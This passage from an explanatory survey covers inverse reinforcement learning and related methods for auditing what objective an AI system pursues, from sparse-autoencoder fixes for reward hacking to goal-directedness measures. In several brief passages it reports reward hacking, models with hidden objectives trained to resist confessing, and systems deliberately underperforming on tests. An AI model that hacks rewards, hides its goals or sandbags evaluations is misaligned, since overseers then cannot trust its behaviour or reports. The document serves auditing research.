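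Beigi and colleagues reduced reward hacking with a single recovered reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the reward model's internal state into a small number of active features, to find how much each feature contributes to the reward. They then looked for features that contributed unusually heavily on known examples of hacking. In models that had learned to favour long answers, these features included needless caveats and repetition.

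Penalising such features worked well in a test where one reward model served as the training reward and another as the true one. The gap between the two scores fell from 1.86 to 0.41, while the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the gap only to 1.42. However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less useful against a kind that nobody has noticed yet. A high posterior variance might flag such a case without labels, but none of these experiments tested that during training.

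### Hidden objectives and frontier models

In all of these IRL studies, the experimenters knew what they had trained the model to do. This gave them a true reward to compare their estimates with, but it also made the inference easier, because someone who knows that the objective concerns toxicity can choose prompts that provoke toxic text. An auditor who doesn't know the objective might choose only prompts where it doesn't affect the output, and both the MAP estimate and the posterior mean would then miss it.

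None of the four IRL studies tested a model with a deliberately hidden objective, which would be a harder test. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an auditing game built around such a model. One technique was to have the model write both sides of a conversation, because the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant would not. Anthropic has since built AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours that an automated investigator examines over several turns. After training against confessing, the most resistant models admitted their behaviour less than 2% of the time. IRL could be valuable in such cases because it relies on a model's choices rather than its admissions.

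These studies also did not test frontier systems. Their largest models had about 8 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues name models with more than 70 billion as a next step. Højmark and colleagues studied a frontier system, OpenAI's o3, but did not fit a reward function. To apply the paired methods to a commercial model, an outside auditor would also need the model from before RLHF, which they may not have.

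## What if the system does not pursue one objective rationally?

The methods so far mostly assume a fixed rule for how a system chooses given its objective, usually optimal choice or the Boltzmann model, and treat only the objective as unknown. But a system may make the same mistake every time, act out of habit or switch between objectives. If the observer treats the rule as unknown too, far more explanations fit the behaviour.

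### One policy, many planners

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann study this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a function that takes R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. One possible planner returns π for every reward function, so without assumptions about the planner, observing π can't rule out any reward function.

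The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's argument to the earlier two-state world, where the system always goes to B. They call pairs like the last three in the table degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | 1 for being in B, 0 for being in A | The system values B |
| Always goes to B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The system has no objective |
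| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for choosing B, 0 for choosing A | The system values doing exactly what it does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for choosing B, 0 for choosing A | The system dislikes what it does but always does it |

Swapping the controls, as in the earlier test for a fixed habit, could rule out these degenerate pairs. But the observer could then write a longer policy that covers both arrangements of the controls and build three new degenerate pairs from it. So observing the system in more environments does not remove the ambiguity.

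### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the degenerate pairs, because none of them is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for the simplest pair can be extended to produce the policy by running the pair's planner on its reward, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs.

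The sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which the reward is reversed and the planner minimises reward to the same degree that the original maximises it. Reversing both signs takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs are almost equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for people, the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture seems less likely to hold for a game-playing program with a simple goal, but even there the degenerate pairs would be only a few instructions longer than the sensible one.

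These comparisons depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to languages that can express the extra instructions briefly. They also sketch a proof that taking running time into account does not solve the problem.

### What happens to the mode and the mean

A simplicity prior usually halves a pair's probability for every extra bit in its program. Pairs that produce the same policy have the same likelihood, so only the prior distinguishes them. The MAP estimate is the pair with the shortest program, which may be degenerate. Even if it is the sensible pair, a small change to the programming language could give a degenerate pair or the mirror image the shortest program instead.

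If a reward function R and its negative have equal probability, they cancel and the posterior mean is zero everywhere. A small difference in complexity prevents exact cancellation. If the pair with −R needs three more bits, it has one-eighth of the weight, and the mean of the two is

(8/9)R − (1/9)R = (7/9)R

This leads to the same best policy as R, so for a planner choosing between these two candidates, the mean depends on the same three bits as the MAP estimate.

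In the earlier ten-pair example, the system always chose the output with more of feature A. Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or −1, where −1 describes a system that tends to pick the worse option. A weight of 1.63 on A with β = 1 predicts the same choices as a weight of −1.63 with β = −1. The posterior therefore has two equal peaks, so there is no unique MAP estimate, and the posterior mean is zero.

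But the posterior standard deviation of the weight is about 1.8, compared with 1 before the observer saw any choices. For the system that was indifferent to feature B, the mean was zero and the standard deviation was only 0.2. The averaged prediction for another pair of the same kind is still 0.82, because the system is likely to choose more A under either peak. Only averaging the rewards loses this information.

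An approximation can also hide the ambiguity. A variational method that fits a single normal distribution would usually capture only one of the two peaks, making the weight appear clearly positive or clearly negative.

The sign of the reward matters to someone who wants to help the system achieve its goal or to predict what it would do if it planned better, but not to someone who only wants to forecast the same kind of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how much harm not knowing it can do. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could cause.

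### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann still think inference may be possible. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the ten-pair example, assuming that β is positive settles the sign.

A follow-up post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, reports that Stuart Russell questioned the practical importance of the result. He cited a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose and won by mistake. The post agrees, but suggests that the observer needs outside knowledge to rule this out, and that language models could supply it because they have learned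 from human writing.

The language model would provide the prior over pairs of planners and rewards. If it assigned a 99.9% probability to Kasparov trying to win, both the MAP estimate and the mean would favour winning. However, the data could not correct a mistaken prior, because the competing pairs predict the same behaviour.

People also disagree about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which individuals changed their minds about which choice was rational. A language model might reproduce one group's judgement or blend several.

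Human writing mostly describes people, and an AI system may fail in ways that people do not. An auditor who assumes that a system is trying its best would also be misled if the system deliberately underperformed on a test.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that human behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, that a reward function can represent human preferences, and that preferences adequately represent human values. If these criticisms also apply to an AI system, a better prior over reward functions would not be enough, because no reward function would describe what the system seeks.

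Another way to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, which suggests that she wants money. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%, which suggests that she wants to flatter him by losing. Both programs can produce the same call, but their code differs. Reading the code helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and a neural network's internal values have no names.

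### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

An observer who fixes the rule in advance avoids this ambiguity but may choose the wrong rule. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors the common rules can tolerate. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error in the inferred reward does not come from a small sample.

| Assumed rule | Inferred reward has the right best policies | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly |
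|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the rule is exactly right | Not guaranteed even if the rule is right |
| Boltzmann model | If the system sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition, but a wrong weight on randomness is harmless | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly robust if the observer only needs to find the best policy. But none of the three rules guarantees even that if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

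For example, suppose a system chooses between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 2 in five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later prize is worth 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18 now, so the system prefers to wait. An observer who knows the value of the first prize but assumes γ = 0.99 would infer that the later prize is worth 1.24, because 1.24 × 0.99⁵ is also 1.18. With the true γ, a later prize of 1.24 is worth only 0.73 now, so a planner that combined the inferred reward with the true γ would take the first prize.

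This result concerns an exact match between policies. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies, but they don't analyse that case. They also note that the problem can disappear if the observer knows the reward belongs to a narrow class.

A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), replaces the exact match with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. It concludes that very mild errors in the rule can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

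This can happen when a system is almost indifferent between two actions. If it takes the first action 50.1% of the time, the inferred reward for that action under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 is 0.004 higher than for the second. If a small disturbance reduces the frequency to 49.9%, the inferred difference becomes −0.004. STARC rescales both rewards to the same size, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible. An auditor who looked at the original scale would see that the system is almost indifferent in both cases.

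### A narrow posterior around the wrong answer

The posterior spread measures disagreement between reward functions under the assumed rule, so it can shrink even if that rule is wrong.

Suppose a system picks the first of two outputs 80% of the time, whatever they contain. In every recorded pair, the first output happens to have one more unit of feature A. The observer doesn't know about this bias and uses the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and a standard normal prior.

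| Recorded pairs | Inferred weight on A | Posterior standard deviation | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.31 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 0.025 | 0 |

After 10,000 pairs, the estimate is about 55 standard deviations from the truth. The MAP estimate and the mean are almost identical, so switching between them would not help. The Boltzmann model's guarantee doesn't apply because the system's most frequent choice reflects its habit rather than its reward.

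Averaging can help if the candidates include the correct explanation. Suppose the observer adds a second unknown, the system's preference for the first position, also with a standard normal prior. As in the earlier example with features A and C, the data then determine only the sum of the two effects, about 1.39. Each effect has a posterior mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the posterior now reflects the ambiguity. The observer could resolve the ambiguity by shuffling the order of the outputs.

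### More than one objective

A system may also pursue different objectives at different times. Suppose an observer records ten conversations, each with ten choices between a long output and a short one. The system always chooses the long output in five conversations and the short one in the other five. If the observer assumes that the system has a single weight on length, they would estimate that weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same result as for a system that is indifferent to length.

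*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) drops the assumption of a single reward function. It uses a Dirichlet process mixture to sort the recorded behaviour into groups, each with its own reward function, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Under this prior, a new recording is more likely to join a large group than a small one, but it always has some chance of starting a new group. In one common setting, the tenth recording has a 10% chance of starting one.

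In the example, a weight of zero gives the record a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Giving each conversation an even chance of a weight of 3 or −3 raises this to about 8 × 10⁻⁶, an improvement that easily outweighs the prior's penalty for a second group. The evidence for two objectives comes from the consistency within each conversation, so the two explanations would have fitted equally well if every conversation had contained only one choice.

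Choi and Kim report that their method outperformed earlier ones on several kinds of problem. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea within a single set of observations, on the grounds that several simple rewards may be easier to find than one complicated reward.

The labels on the groups are arbitrary, so "group 1" may prefer long outputs in one posterior sample and short outputs in the next. Averaging the reward of group 1 over all the samples would then give zero again. The observer can avoid this by averaging the predictions for a particular conversation instead.

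### Does the system have a goal at all?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. Two mathematical tests based on this idea differ in how they treat the unknown goal.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of a moving object's path through a grid with four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes takes a wrong step. They average the probability of the path over all the devices and over all four goals, then apply Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities for the two explanations.

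The table gives the negative logarithm of each average. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
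| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |
| Changes target, if agents have one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Changes target, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The last two rows describe the same path. If each agent has one fixed goal, the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one, but if agents can switch goals, the odds favour an agent by about 700 trillion to one. As in the example with the ten conversations, an observer who assumes a single objective can mistake an agent with several goals for a system with none.

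This method averages the probability of the path, not the rewards, so opposite goals would not cancel out. Averaging also penalises explanations that could fit almost anything. For the random path, Orseau and colleagues list how often the object took each action in each situation. The device rule that best fits those counts scores about 118, while the random choice among four actions that actually produced the path scores about 137. Picking the best-fitting device would therefore favour the device explanation for matching chance patterns. The choice matters less for the agent explanation, because with only four goals, using the best one instead of the average would improve its score by at most 1.4, which wouldn't change any verdict in the table.

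MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take the best-fitting goal instead. Their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction over random guessing. For a single decision and a known utility function U, which plays the role of the reward, it is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s)] + log n

where π_β is the Boltzmann policy for U, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the system actually does. If the goal is unknown, the method also takes the maximum over all the utility functions under consideration.

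In their example, a mouse can move towards some cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If it always moves towards the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. A reward and its negative therefore do not cancel out in MEG, but the MEG value does not show which of the two the system pursues.

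Suppose an observer watches the mouse ten times. The next table uses a ratio to compare the hypothesis that the mouse is responding to the cheese with the hypothesis that it moves at random. A ratio above 1 favours a response to the cheese. To isolate the effect of averaging instead of maximising, one column uses the best-fitting probability of moving towards the cheese, and the other averages over all probabilities from 0 to 1 with equal weight.

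| Moves towards the cheese | Estimated MEG | Ratio with the best fit | Ratio with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 0.78 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.19 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 | 1,024 | 93 |

With seven moves towards the cheese, the best fit favours a goal, but the average favours chance. The best fit can never favour chance, because random movement is one of the possibilities it includes. A positive MEG from a small sample is therefore weak evidence of a goal. This problem shrinks as the observer collects more data and doesn't arise if the observer knows the policy exactly.

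Taking the maximum can also change which goal the system appears to have. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a grid world with a cliff and between one and four goal squares. With four goal squares, MEG was 18.9 for the true reward and 35.4 for the best utility function a neural network found. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true one. With one goal square, the best function found scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, the maximum must be at least 37.8, so the search probably missed the best fit.

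If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the degenerate pair that rewards a system for whatever it does is allowed. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as states. The score then depends on which variables the observer chooses, so they warn that a low score may mean only that the observer chose the wrong ones.

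The two tests also differ in what they compare a goal with. If an object runs in circles through open cells, a utility function that rewards those cells narrows the prediction of its next move from four options to two, which is enough for half the maximum MEG. Orseau and colleagues' test classifies the object as a device, both because the test includes reactive rules and because its only goals are the four balloons. The two tests would still disagree if Orseau and colleagues used a maximum instead of an average.

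Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test can be objective. In their example, a mouse may behave the same way whether it wants this particular cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues' result with four goal squares is an example of this difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that when two mice compete, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

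They conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues largely accept this, since they describe their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior knowledge. Two observers who disagree about whether a system has a goal can still test their views by comparing how well their models predict what it does next.
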